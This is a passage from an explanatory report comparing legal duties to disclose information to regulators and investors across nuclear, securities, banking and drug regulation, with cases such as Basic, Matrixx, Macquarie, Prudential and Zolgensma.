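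The agency gave the rulemaking a low priority, and the commissioners voted 3–1 to end it in 2019, according to Schneidmiller (2019) in *NRC Terminates Rulemaking on Regulatory Application Accuracy*. The NRC said it had found no immediate safety concern and only one case, not addressed by an existing rule, of safety-significant bad information in a topical report. Commissioner Annie Caputo was confident that the staff's reviews would catch errors. Jeff Baran, who voted against, called the gap a "regulatory loophole" and noted that the staff had called the requirement fundamental four years earlier. Lieberman objected that the NRC would still punish only deliberate errors by these firms, not careless ones.

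Part 21 narrows the gap because it also applies to firms that supply safety-related parts and services to nuclear plants. A supplier that finds a serious defect in a valve it has sold must report it. But an honest error in a report submitted for approval need not involve such a defect, and suppliers have no general duty to volunteer other significant information. The NRC's confidence in its reviews is also a weak argument where the reviewers depend on the firm for the facts. In its own cask example, the staff had reviewed and approved the programme before an inspection revealed the problem.

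### The 2026 rewrite

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to review and rewrite its regulations. Nuclear News' *NRC news* (2026) reported in March that officials expected to meet the order's deadline of 23 November 2026. By September the expected date for the final version of the rule that matters most here, "Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight", had slipped to 31 March 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

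The NRC proposed that rule in September 2026. According to gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, the agency said it would clarify and update the reporting of defects and noncompliance under Part 21, update the requirements for reporting non-emergency events under 50.72, and reduce routine reporting and record-keeping. The agency's list of main changes does not mention 50.9, so a major change to that section is unlikely. A smaller change is still possible, because the rule would amend Part 50, which contains both 50.9 and 50.72, as well as Part 21 (Health Physics Society, *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments*).

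An earlier NRC plan suggests which event reports are most at risk. In 2018 a petitioner asked the agency to abolish all the non-emergency notifications in 50.72. The NRC instead drafted a proposal to remove six, including reports of news releases, emergency cooling discharges and conditions that could have disabled a safety function. The proposal would have kept reports of required shutdowns and of degraded or unanalysed conditions. The agency argued that the reports it wanted to drop were unimportant to safety, did not need a prompt response or duplicated other sources. It estimated undiscounted net savings of about $8.1 million over the remaining life of the plants.

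Paragraph (b) would not necessarily cover an event whose listed trigger was dropped. If 50.73 still required a 60-day written report, paragraph (b) would not apply, because another rule would already cover the event. The NRC's first formal notice of some events could therefore come after 60 days instead of eight hours. Resident inspectors, the NRC staff stationed at each plant, might well hear sooner, but only informally.

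A companion proposal from July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, could make the agency more dependent on suppliers' own accounts. It would offer plants an alternative set of quality assurance requirements and, where appropriate, end NRC oversight of some suppliers. The proposal's summary includes no change to 50.9 that would close the gap Lieberman identified.

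The NRC is also reducing its inspections of operating plants. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that the Commission has approved changes that cut resources for safety inspections by about 38% and security inspections by about 50%. If the chance of catching a company that hides a problem fell in proportion to safety inspections, fines would have to rise by about 60% to have the same deterrent effect. The chance may fall by less, because the agency also learns of problems in other ways.

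## When may a company stay silent in financial law?

Unlike the NRC's rules, American securities law lets a publicly traded company stay silent about a fact, even one its investors would badly want to know, unless a specific rule requires disclosure. It mainly prohibits misleading people. Europe and Australia instead impose a general duty to tell the market, with exceptions. British banks and insurers also owe a wider duty to their supervisors, which is the closest financial equivalent to the nuclear rule.

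### What Rule 10b-5 prohibits

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, wrote Rule 10b-5 to combat fraud. Part (b) of the rule makes it unlawful to make an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also prohibits half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they omit a material fact. Both the SEC and investors can sue under the rule. Silence alone can breach the wider rule when an executive who knows a material secret about the company trades its shares without first disclosing the secret.

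The leading case on silence is the Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Executives of Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, began discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering in September 1976. In 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger. In December 1978, its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued, arguing that the false statements had kept the price down.

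Basic would probably have been safe if it had said nothing. In a footnote that later courts have often quoted, the justices wrote that silence is not misleading under the rule unless the company has a duty to disclose. A reply of "no comment" generally counts as silence. The shareholders had a case because Basic had issued denials.

The Court still had to decide whether merger talks that might collapse were material. It adopted a test from an earlier case about shareholder votes. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The earlier case had set the threshold fairly high because executives afraid of liability might otherwise overwhelm shareholders with trivial information.

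Basic wanted a simpler rule, under which merger talks became material only once the companies had agreed on price and structure. The justices objected that this would let a company lie about its negotiations until then. They told courts to consider both how likely an event is and how large it would be. If a share is worth $20 on its own and would fetch $46 in a merger, a 10% chance of the merger adds $2.60, or 13%, to its value, so even an unlikely merger could matter to an investor.

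The Court also allowed the shareholders to presume that they had relied on the denials, because the market price reflects what companies say in public. Otherwise, each shareholder would have had to prove that they had read and believed the statements. The presumption lets thousands of investors sue together, so a misleading sentence can cost a company a great deal of money.

### Weak evidence can still be material

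While *Basic* concerned an event that might not happen, Matrixx Initiatives faced uncertainty about whether its product was causing harm. It sold Zicam, a cold remedy applied inside the nose. According to *Supreme Court Rules Against Zicam Maker* (Liptak, 2011), investors alleged that between 1999 and 2004 the company received reports that Zicam might have caused some users to lose their sense of smell. Matrixx did not disclose the reports, and in 2003 it described itself as "poised for growth". After a television programme covered the possible link in February 2004, Matrixx's share price fell by nearly a quarter.

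Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so many. In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to adopt any such cut-off. According to National Law Review's summary, the Court reasoned that doctors and drug regulators act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so reasonable investors may do so too. Courts must consider the source, content and context of the reports.

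The proposed cut-off would have excluded some evidence of a large increase in risk. Suppose one person in 10,000 would lose their sense of smell over some period without using a product, and three of the product's 10,000 users lose theirs over the same period. Chance alone would produce three or more cases about 8% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Yet the best estimate from these figures is that the product triples the risk. The company may also be unable to run this test, because it does not know how many affected customers never contacted it.

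The ruling does not make every complaint material. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright-Line Test for Materiality* points out that statistical significance remains relevant. It also notes that the justices gave great weight to a press release in which Matrixx suggested that studies had confirmed that Zicam did not cause loss of smell, although the company had conducted no such studies.

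A company also has no duty to disclose information just because it is material. The justices noted that companies can control what they must disclose under Rule 10b-5 by controlling what they say. A company that made no claims about its prospects or its product's safety could have kept the same reports from investors without violating the rule, regardless of what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required it to report about side effects.

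### When a company breaks a duty to disclose

In *Macquarie*, investors alleged that the company did have a duty to disclose information to them. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a subsidiary that stored liquids in large tanks. Its largest product was No. 6 fuel oil, which is typically close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, capped the sulphur content of ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the No. 6 fuel oil market had declined, and its share price fell about 41%.

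An investor, Moab Partners, sued, relying mainly on Item 303 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must put in their filings. Item 303 requires management to describe "known trends or uncertainties" that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on sales or income. It is a duty to file scheduled reports, because the company must include this information in its quarterly and annual filings. A trial judge dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court in New York revived it. It held that breaking a disclosure rule such as Item 303 could support a fraud claim under Rule 10b-5(b) even if the silence had not made any particular statement misleading. Appeals courts elsewhere had disagreed.

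The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with Macquarie on this question in 2024. Rule 10b-5(b) requires a company to disclose the facts needed to keep its "statements made" from misleading, so a court must first identify a statement.

Moab and the federal government reasonably replied that investors know Item 303 requires management to describe every known trend, so they will read a report that mentions no threat as a sign that management knows of none. Grossman's apple buyers draw a similar inference from an unlabelled box. The Court answered that this reasoning would turn every missing item into a half-truth and make the words "statements made" superfluous. It added that Rule 10b-5 targets fraud, which differs from failure to disclose.

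The NRC's 1976 VEPCO ruling, by contrast, treated omissions as false statements, and differences in enforcement may help justify the different rules. Only the NRC could fine VEPCO, and its fines were small. If pure omissions counted as fraud under Rule 10b-5, every shareholder who bought before an omission came to light could join a lawsuit over a paragraph missing from an annual report.

The Court did not decide what counts as a statement or when a statement becomes a half-truth. If a company lists five threats to its business and omits a sixth that it knows is worse, investors can still argue that the list was misleading. A company therefore takes more risk by discussing a subject selectively than by avoiding it. The Court also did not decide whether other parts of Rule 10b-5, which prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices, could cover pure omissions.

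### Where omissions still lead to liability

Congress had already made companies liable for pure omissions in Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. The section applies to the registration statement, the document a company files before selling securities to the public. Investors can sue if that document contains a falsehood or a half-truth, or if it leaves out a fact "required to be stated therein". They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. This stronger rule has a narrower scope, since it covers only one kind of document, and only people who can trace their securities to that document may sue.

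Section 11 is strictest when a company is raising money from the public, much as a nuclear regulator can demand the most when a company is applying for a licence. It does not cover a fact that emerges two years after the sale, unless the company sells more securities.

The SEC can also punish a company that leaves required information out of its regular reports. Federal law requires companies to file reports that comply with the SEC's rules, so the agency can act on an Item 303 violation without identifying a misleading statement. The Court cited this power in response to Moab's warning that companies would enjoy "broad immunity" for omissions if investors could not sue over them. But the SEC may have other priorities, and without investor suits, a breach of Item 303 that makes no statement misleading now goes unpunished unless the agency acts.

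### Form 8-K and its four-day clock

American public companies report on a schedule, usually every quarter. Between those reports, they must file a Form 8-K, which the SEC calls a current report, when certain listed events occur. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* explains that the deadline for most of these events is four business days.

| Item | What triggers a report | What the trigger depends on |
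|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | The company enters bankruptcy proceedings | An outside event |
| 3.01 | A stock exchange warns that the company no longer meets its listing rules | An outside event |
| 4.01 | The company's auditor resigns, or the company dismisses it | A decision by either party |
| 5.02 | A director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates | A director's decision |
| 2.06 | The company makes a material cut to the recorded value of its assets | The company's own conclusion |
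| 4.02 | The company or its auditor concludes that nobody should rely on earlier accounts because of an error | The conclusion of either |
| 1.05 | The company determines that a cyber incident is material | The company's own conclusion |
| 8.01 | Anything else the company thinks important | Voluntary |

Item 4.02 covers a case that a ban on false statements handles badly. A company may publish accounts containing an honest mistake that nobody notices for a year. It did not lie, but once it concludes that the accounts are unreliable, it must say so within days, even if it has not yet corrected the figures. Investors also get a warning under Item 4.01, which requires a company to disclose certain disagreements with a departing auditor. For example, the company must report if the auditor has said that it can no longer trust management's statements.

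Form 8-K requires companies to report only specific listed events. Item 8.01 allows a company to report other events but does not oblige it to. A company can therefore wait until its next quarterly report to disclose a serious development that no mandatory item covers, and even then it must disclose the development only if a rule such as Item 303 requires it.

Item 1.05, which the SEC added in 2023, requires a company to describe the material aspects of a cyber incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. The SEC's guide for small companies emphasises that the four days run from the date the company determines that the incident is material, not from its discovery. To discourage stalling, the rule also requires companies to make that decision "without unreasonable delay". Section 50.9(b) of the nuclear regulations has a similar starting point but no such requirement.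 If the Attorney General finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety, the company can wait longer, up to 120 days in extraordinary circumstances.

Companies have not used the mandatory item very often. In the two years after the SEC clarified the item's scope in 2024, 29 companies reported a material incident under Item 1.05 and 50 disclosed one voluntarily, according to a count by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton cited in American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*.

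Five banking groups want to abolish the item. SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking*, which the securities industry's trade association and its allies filed in May 2025, argues that the deadline forces companies to make "often premature" disclosures that are of little use to investors. Companies do sometimes have to revise their reports. River Financial filed its first notice on 25 June 2026 and then amended it three times, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a data vendor's guide. The groups also argue that other attackers can learn from a filing which companies are vulnerable. Criminals have used the deadline to put pressure on victims in ransom negotiations, and one gang reported its own victim to the SEC.

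Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told American Banker that calling the filings a roadmap for attackers was "a stretch", because companies do not have to reveal the vulnerability or how the attackers got in. He answers the strongest form of the banks' claim, but not the argument about ransom, in which the harm comes from revealing that the company considers the attack material.

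The item was still mandatory in August 2026, but its future was uncertain. In January, SEC Chair Atkins opened a broad review of corporate disclosure (*SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026), and Hester Peirce, who voted against the cyber rule in 2023, now belongs to the commission's majority. In its *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), SIFMA asked the agency to return to "a materiality-centered, principles-based disclosure framework". Free Writings reports that if the SEC won't repeal the item, the banks want it to cover only incidents that cause actual harm and material disruption, as the banking regulators' separate rule does.

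That separate rule requires banks to notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred. Without Item 1.05, the regulator would still hear about a major attack on a bank, in confidence and sooner than investors do now. Dalton calls confidential notice and public reports complementary, because investors use the public reports to judge how well a company manages its risks. Many other public companies have no regulator like a bank's, so repealing Item 1.05 could remove the only prompt federal report they have to make.

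The SEC also wants to relax scheduled reporting. PLI's *Two Major ACT (Advance, Clarify and Transform) Proposed Rules* notes that on 5 May 2026 the agency proposed letting companies report every six months. If the SEC adopts the proposal, companies could wait about twice as long to report a fact that Form 8-K does not cover.

### A general duty to tell the market

The European Union uses a general rule instead of a list. Article 17 of its Market Abuse Regulation requires a listed company to publish inside information that directly concerns it "as soon as possible", so a company can breach the rule by staying silent. Inside information is precise, not yet public and likely to have a significant effect on the share price if published.

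In Europe, the duty to disclose can arise before a decision is final, as the resignation of Daimler's chief executive shows. In May 2005 Jürgen Schrempp told the chairman of the supervisory board that he planned to leave early. The company announced his departure in late July, after the board approved it, and the shares rose sharply. An investor who had sold beforehand sued, and in 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an intermediate step in a drawn-out process could itself be inside information. Under Rule 10b-5, Daimler could have stayed silent as long as it did not deny that Schrempp was leaving.

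European companies may delay an announcement at their own risk if immediate disclosure is likely to harm their legitimate interests and they can keep the information confidential. Until 2026 the delay also had to be unlikely to mislead the public. After publishing the information, a company must tell its market regulator about the delay.

Since 5 June 2026, companies have had to publish only the final event of a protracted process, such as merger talks, and not the intermediate steps. Those steps can still be inside information, so insiders may not trade on them, and a company must publish them if it can no longer keep them confidential. This exemption does not cover a sudden discovery, because a discovery is not a stage in a longer process. Another change that day replaced the condition that a delay must not mislead the public. A company may now delay disclosure only if the information it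 withholds does not contradict its latest public communication on the same subject. This is close to the American rule on half-truths, but it applies to companies that already have a duty to disclose.

Australia's rule is stricter about timing. A company listed on the ASX, the country's main stock exchange, must tell the exchange "immediately" once it becomes aware of information that a reasonable person would expect to have a material effect on its share price. It can stay silent only if the information remains confidential, a reasonable person would not expect disclosure, and the matter falls into a category named in the rule, such as an unfinished negotiation or a trade secret. The Corporations Act gives the rule legal force.

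ANZ, one of the country's largest banks, broke the rule in 2015 when it sold A$2.5 billion of new shares without announcing that the underwriting banks would have to take about A$754 million to A$790 million of them. A federal court fined it A$900,000 in 2023.

Both regimes use the share price as their test, so they are poor at identifying danger. A finding that matters greatly to public safety may be too small, too uncertain or too remote from sales to move a large company's shares, while a lost contract, for example, can move them without endangering anybody. A safety regulator that copied the word "material" from securities law would need to define it by what matters to an official deciding how to protect the public, rather than to an investor.

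### Telling the supervisor

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises British financial firms. Its Principle 11 requires them to deal with regulators openly and cooperatively, and to disclose anything relating to the firm "of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice". This catch-all duty applies whether or not the firm has recognised the information as significant, whereas the nuclear rule applies only once a company has done so.

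The FCA's handbook makes the principle more specific. A firm must notify the regulator immediately if it has information that reasonably suggests a serious problem has occurred or may occur in the foreseeable future, such as something that could seriously harm its customers. It must also notify the FCA if it learns that information it provided may have been false or incomplete, or may have changed materially. This last rule would require the AI developer in the earlier example to notify its regulator in May, because the test result materially changed what it had told the regulator in March.

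The case of the insurer Prudential shows how this duty differs from disclosure to investors. In early 2010 Prudential was secretly negotiating to buy AIA, the Asian business of the American insurer AIG, for $35.5 billion. It planned to raise £14.5 billion from its shareholders, which would have been the largest such fundraising in British history. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, met the company on 12 February and asked about its strategy in Asia and its plans to raise capital. Prudential did not mention the deal, and the FSA learned of it after a leak to the press on 27 February. The purchase collapsed that June.

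Prudential had good reason not to tell the market, since disclosure rules let companies keep merger talks confidential. Telling the regulator would not have made the talks public, because British law restricts what a supervisor may pass on. Investors use information to set a price, so they must all receive it at once to prevent some from profiting at the others' expense. The supervisor needed it to decide whether Prudential would be safe once the deal had transformed it. In March 2013 the FSA fined the group £30 million and publicly censured its chief executive, Tidjane Thiam. Of the fine, £16 million was for the insurance subsidiary's breach of Principle 11, and £14 million was for the parent company's similar failure towards the authority that oversaw its stock-exchange listing.

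In the Goldman Sachs case, the bank failed to report something the regulator had not asked about. The SEC was investigating a mortgage investment that the bank had sold, and in September 2009 its staff warned Fabrice Tourre, an employee who had moved to London, that they planned to recommend charges against him. Tourre held FSA approval to work in the City, but Goldman did not tell the FSA about the warning. The FSA found out when the SEC sued publicly in April 2010. It accepted that Goldman had not set out to hide anything and blamed the bank's failure to get the news to the right people. In September 2010 it fined Goldman's London arm £17.5 million, reduced from £25 million for settling early, for weak controls and for breaching Principle 11.

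The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the financial soundness of banks, enforces a nearly identical rule. In December 2021 it fined Standard Chartered £46.55 million over errors in its reports of how much cash it could raise in a crisis. The bank had taken about four months to tell the PRA about one of them, while it investigated internally. That delay would have been much easier to defend if the time limit for reporting started only once a company had finished deciding what a fact meant.

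Parliament has also placed a duty to report on some outsiders. Auditors must tell the FCA if they reasonably believe that a firm they audit may have broken certain rules or committed certain offences. PwC suspected fraud at London Capital & Finance, a seller of high-risk bonds, while auditing its 2016 accounts, but did not report its suspicions. London Capital & Finance collapsed in 2019, and in August 2024 the FCA fined PwC £15 million, the regulator's first fine against an audit firm. PwC had eventually satisfied itself that the accounts were accurate, but that did not excuse its failure to report.

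A duty as broad as Principle 11 raises the problem of fair warning that troubled the court in Safavian's case. A firm may have to guess what an official would reasonably expect to hear, and a cautious one may report far too much. This is more tolerable than it would be in American criminal law because a breach of Principle 11 does not in itself lead to prison, only to regulatory penalties, and because large firms have supervisors they can ask before deciding. A company in a newly regulated industry might have no supervisor to ask.

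## What must a drug company report without being asked?

American drug law is more specific than Britain's Principle 11 because it defines which findings a company must report to the FDA and how quickly. The definitions change as a drug moves from trials to the market, so it helps to follow one drug. Suppose a company is developing a new arthritis pill, and early tests show that it can raise liver enzymes in the blood, a possible sign of liver damage.

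### During trials

Before testing the pill on people, the company must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. It normally also gives the doctors who run the trials, known as investigators, a brochure describing the drug and its known side effects. The federal rule for this stage, 21 CFR 312.32 (eCFR, *IND safety reporting*), requires the company to report an event that meets three conditions.

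The event must be *serious*. Serious events include death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability, birth defects, and other events that could lead to one of these without treatment.

It must also be *unexpected*, meaning the brochure does not list it or lists it only in a milder or vaguer form. If the arthritis brochure lists raised liver enzymes and a patient's liver tissue starts to die, the event is unexpected because it is more severe.

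Finally, it must be a *suspected* reaction, meaning that some evidence suggests the drug caused it. One case is enough if the event is rare and drugs are a well-known cause, as with severe liver injury. One or a few cases may also be enough if drugs seldom cause the event but it hardly ever happens in that group of patients, as with a torn tendon. For common events, such as heart attacks among elderly patients, the company has to check whether they occur more often in people taking the drug than in a comparison group.

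An event is "unexpected" if the company has not already told investigators about it, even if a scientist might have predicted it. Suppose the brochure warns that other pills of the same type have destroyed patients' livers. Liver failure in the arthritis trial is still unexpected, because the brochure does not list it for this pill. A company can therefore reduce what it must report only by disclosing more in advance.

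The FDA limits how far a company can avoid reporting by listing every imaginable side effect in advance. The rule on similar drugs blocks the easiest way of doing this. Meredith Chuk, an FDA medical officer, explained in Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events* (2017) that the agency also expects the list to contain only events that the company suspects or has confirmed the drug causes. Even for a listed reaction, the company must still report a clinically important rise in how often it occurs.

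The company must notify the FDA and every investigator testing the drug within 15 calendar days of determining that the event qualifies for reporting. If an unexpected reaction kills a patient or threatens their life, the company must tell the FDA within seven days of first receiving the information. For example, if a hospital tells the company on 1 March that an arthritis patient is close to death from liver failure, and the evidence suggests the pill caused it, the company must tell the FDA by 8 March. Before the FDA rewrote the rule in 2010, the 15-day period also began when the company first received the information.

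A drug company must report any study, its own or someone else's, that suggests a significant risk to people taking the drug, even if nobody has been hurt. For example, it must report an animal test showing that the drug causes cancer. This duty is a closer match than the nuclear event lists for the situation of an AI developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a test.

The rule also limits how much a company can gain by ignoring bad news. The company must promptly review and investigate safety information it receives from any source, including foreign regulators and unpublished papers.

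### After approval

Once the FDA has approved the pill, its label replaces the brochure as the standard for what is unexpected. The main rule is then 21 CFR 314.80 (eCFR, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*). The company must send an "alert report" on every serious and unexpected event within 15 calendar days of first hearing about it.

After a drug is approved, the company generally must report harm to patients even without evidence that the drug caused it. A doctor who reports one patient's illness can rarely show what caused it, but the FDA can look for a pattern across many such reports. For events in its own post-approval studies, the company must send an alert only if it concludes that the drug may well have caused them. The rule also covers harm from overdose, abuse and withdrawal, and even a drug's failure to work.

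The duty extends to any manufacturer, packer or distributor named on the label. Such a firm can report to the FDA or pass the case to the approval holder within five days. Drug law is stricter here than the nuclear rules, which impose no general duty on suppliers to volunteer safety information.

Product faults have a separate rule and a shorter deadline. Under 21 CFR 314.81 (*Other postmarketing reports*, eCFR), the company must send a field alert within three working days of learning that pills already on the market are contaminated, have significantly deteriorated, don't meet their specification or could be mistaken for another product. Companies need little judgment to recognize these faults, and faulty pills stay on sale during any delay.

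| Stage | What triggers a report | Reporting clock |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Unexpected fatal or life-threatening suspected reaction | 7 days from first receipt |
| Trial | Any other serious, unexpected suspected reaction | 15 days from the company's determination |
| Trial | A study or laboratory test suggesting a significant risk to people, or a rise in a listed serious reaction | 15 days from the company's determination |
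| On the market | Serious and unexpected event | 15 days from first receipt |
| On the market | Contaminated, deteriorated, substandard or confusable product | 3 working days from receipt |
| On the market | Most other adverse events | Every quarter for three years, then every year |
| On the market | Significant new information that might affect safety, effectiveness or labelling | Annual report, due within 60 days of the approval's anniversary |

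The last row is broad enough to cover significant information that the other rows miss, but it works on a yearly schedule. If the company learns something significant the day after an anniversary, it may not have to report it under this row for 14 months. The rule treats a trial as complete only a year after it ends, so a summary of an unpublished trial may not be due until more than two years after the trial ends, although any significant safety finding belongs in an earlier report.

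Approval therefore loosens the duty to report laboratory findings just when many more people start taking the drug. During trials, if an animal test suggested that the arthritis pill causes cancer, the company would have to tell the FDA within 15 days of determining that the result qualifies for reporting. After approval, the reporting rules would let the company wait until its annual report. Other rules reduce the gap by requiring a company to add a warning to the label once it has reasonable evidence of a serious hazard. But the company may spend months deciding whether the evidence is good enough, so a warning can come later than a report of the result would.

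If a company doesn't make the required reports, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval. To make companies less afraid of reporting, the rules also state that a report is not an admission that the drug caused harm.

### The wider European duty

The European Union also sets deadlines for reporting individual reactions, and it adds a broader duty. Article 23 of its medicines directive, 2001/83/EC, requires the holder of an authorisation to pass on "forthwith" any new information that "might influence the evaluation of the benefits and risks" of the medicine. Companies must report both positive and negative results, including those for uses and patient groups that the authorisation does not cover. A parallel regulation imposes the same duty for medicines that the EU authorises centrally.

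The arthritis company would therefore have to send European regulators its animal test results promptly, before deciding whether the label needed a new warning. The duty depends on how the information might affect an official's assessment. Unlike the American nuclear rule, it applies even if the company has not recognised the information as significant. It also does not use share prices to decide what matters, which is a weakness of the EU's own rules for listed companies.

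The directive is broad enough that two honest companies could disagree about whether an ambiguous study qualifies. "Might influence" is a low threshold, and "forthwith" sets no date by which a company must finish checking a result. The American alert rules are easier to follow because they rely on labels, injuries and calendar days. They also miss more, since they require prompt reports mainly of individual cases and product faults and leave most other findings to the annual report.

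### Too many reports

Even the narrower American triggers have produced more reports than officials can easily use. Jarow, Casak, Chuk and colleagues (2016), in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, examined the reports that companies send under the trial rule. The FDA's office for cancer and blood-disease drugs received an average of 17,686 a year between 2006 and 2014. The FDA team picked 160 reports at random from those submitted in 2015 and found only 22, or 14%, informative. Given the sample size, the true share was probably between 9% and 20%.

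Most of the reports should not have been sent as urgent notices. *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) reports that 54% described events the company had listed as expected. Only 38 of the 160 met all three conditions, and 16 of those 38 described events that officials would anticipate among such patients anyway. People with advanced cancer, for example, often go into hospital because of the cancer. Chuk said that in half of the cases the company had not said whether it thought the drug was to blame. She thought the worst effect of the uninformative reports was that they made real warning signs much harder to spot.

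The audit is a limited guide to reporting duties in general. Cancer patients suffer many serious events whatever drug they take, so reports about them are probably less likely than most to reflect a drug's effects. The audit also covered only the reports companies had sent, so it can't show how many dangers they failed to report, or whether a stricter threshold would have excluded some of the 22 useful reports.

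The FDA had already tried to reduce uninformative reports by rewriting the trial rule in 2010, as Gouge, an FDA lawyer, describes in the slides *Sponsor Responsibilities*. The old rule covered events "associated with the use of the drug". The FDA first proposed to cover any event unless the company could rule out a connection with the drug. That would have covered nearly everything, because nobody can prove that a drug played no part in a sick patient's death. The final rule required evidence suggesting that the drug caused the event. Yet Jarow and colleagues found that the number of reports for each drug under study rose slightly after the change.

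They blamed differences between countries' rules, fear of liability and unclear thresholds for comparing groups of patients. Fear of liability encourages unnecessary reports because a company that wrongly stays silent may face prosecution or lawsuits, while one that sends a useless report loses very little. When nuclear companies predicted a flood of reports, the NRC answered that they would have to report only what they had themselves recognised as significant. Drug reporting weakens that answer, because drug companies also decide for themselves whether a trial event qualifies, and many report events that don't. But trials produce far more possible events than reactors, so nuclear companies might have sent fewer reports anyway.

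Companies can reduce the number of uninformative reports they send. Chuk said that those that had invested in following the 2010 rule had seen a "drastic reduction" in their reports. Later guidance has focused on when companies should not report. Gouge says that an event that fails any of the three conditions should not be submitted as a trial safety report.

Some dangers are harder to find because they show up only when groups of patients are compared. In a typical trial, neither the doctors nor the company's trial staff know which patients are taking the drug, and finding out early can bias the results. Draft guidance in 2015 recommended that a safety committee compare the groups as the trial went on. Companies complained that repeated comparisons would endanger their trials.

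The FDA's next draft accepted a different method, in which the company first predicts how often an event would occur without the drug. Suppose the arthritis company expects ten heart attacks among 2,000 patients, half of whom are taking the pill, and counts 20. It doesn't yet know who took what, but the total is high enough to justify a check by a separate team. If 15 of the 20 patients were taking the pill, the company may have to report. The difference doesn't have to be statistically significant, which matches the Supreme Court's position in the Matrixx case about investors. Gouge adds that if the FDA disagrees with the company's conclusion, it will focus on how the company reached it. That should make a careful company less afraid to leave out a doubtful case.

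The FDA announced the final version of the guidance on 16 December 2025, with further changes to reduce the need to look at who is taking the drug (FDA, 2025). The guidance isn't binding, and it keeps the three conditions unchanged (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances for sponsors and investigators*). To make large numbers of reports easier to handle, the FDA has also required commercial companies since April 2026 to file individual trial cases as structured electronic data instead of PDF files, so that officials can sort and analyse them with software (FDA, 2026).

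Other people also have to read the reports, and software at the FDA doesn't help them. Every investigator receives a copy, and the National Institutes of Health's *Guidance on submitting IND safety reports to the IRB* tells NIH researchers to send every report to the board that oversees the ethics of their trials.

### Zolgensma: a false application

The reporting rules focus on danger to patients and do not always cover a discovery that the evidence behind an approval is false. On 24 May 2019, the FDA approved Zolgensma, a gene therapy for infants with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. On 28 June, its maker, the Novartis subsidiary AveXis, told the FDA that someone had manipulated data from animal tests in the company's application.

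The FDA's *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy* made the problem public that August. It said that AveXis had known of the manipulation before the approval. The false data were a small part of the application and concerned tests AveXis had used to develop its manufacturing process. The results from the trials on children were still valid, so the FDA kept Zolgensma on the market. The agency warned that it might seek civil or criminal penalties.

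AveXis had first heard the allegation in mid-March and was investigating it while the FDA finished its review. *FDA Addresses Product-Testing Issues in Mfg Process for Novartis' Gene Therapy Zolgensma*, in the trade publication DCAT Value Chain Insights, described the June notice as voluntary self-disclosure. The notice was voluntary in that the FDA hadn't asked for it, but AveXis gave it only after receiving the approval. Novartis later promised to tell the FDA about any credible allegation concerning the data in a pending application within five business days. In early 2020 the FDA closed its inspection without imposing a penalty.

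The application contained false statements in the sense used here, because the data were untrue when AveXis submitted them. Whether that was a crime depended on who knew then that the data were untrue. The company's silence between March and May probably didn't breach the trial reporting rule, since altered data about a manufacturing test do not by themselves suggest a significant risk to patients. No one had reported a serious reaction or a failed batch that would have met another listed trigger for reporting.

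AveXis's silence most clearly went against a duty to correct an application, but American law set no explicit deadline for doing so. In 2010 the FDA proposed requiring companies to report suspected falsification of data within 45 days of learning about it. That deadline would have passed around the end of April 2019, more than three weeks before the approval, but the FDA had never finalized the proposal. In its public statement, the agency relied on the general duty to submit "truthful, complete and accurate" data. After the *Safavian* decision, prosecutors who wanted to charge AveXis with concealment would have had to find a more specific duty to disclose. They might instead have argued that the company kept using a document it knew to be false, though AveXis could have replied that it knew only of an allegation.

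The FDA's tolerance made sense for patients, who would not have benefited from losing an effective treatment. But it weakened other applicants' incentive to disclose problems early. An applicant that discloses before a decision risks a delay, while AveXis, which waited, got its approval on time and paid no fine. The nuclear regulator's 1987 policy was better on this point because it generally spared companies that corrected an error before the agency relied on it.

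### Avandia: missing annual reports

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) broke an existing reporting duty between 2001 and 2007 by leaving safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia out of its annual reports to the FDA, according to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012). The missing data included two studies that GSK did because European regulators were worried about the drug's effects on the heart. The FDA later added two prominent warnings to the label, about heart failure and heart attacks.

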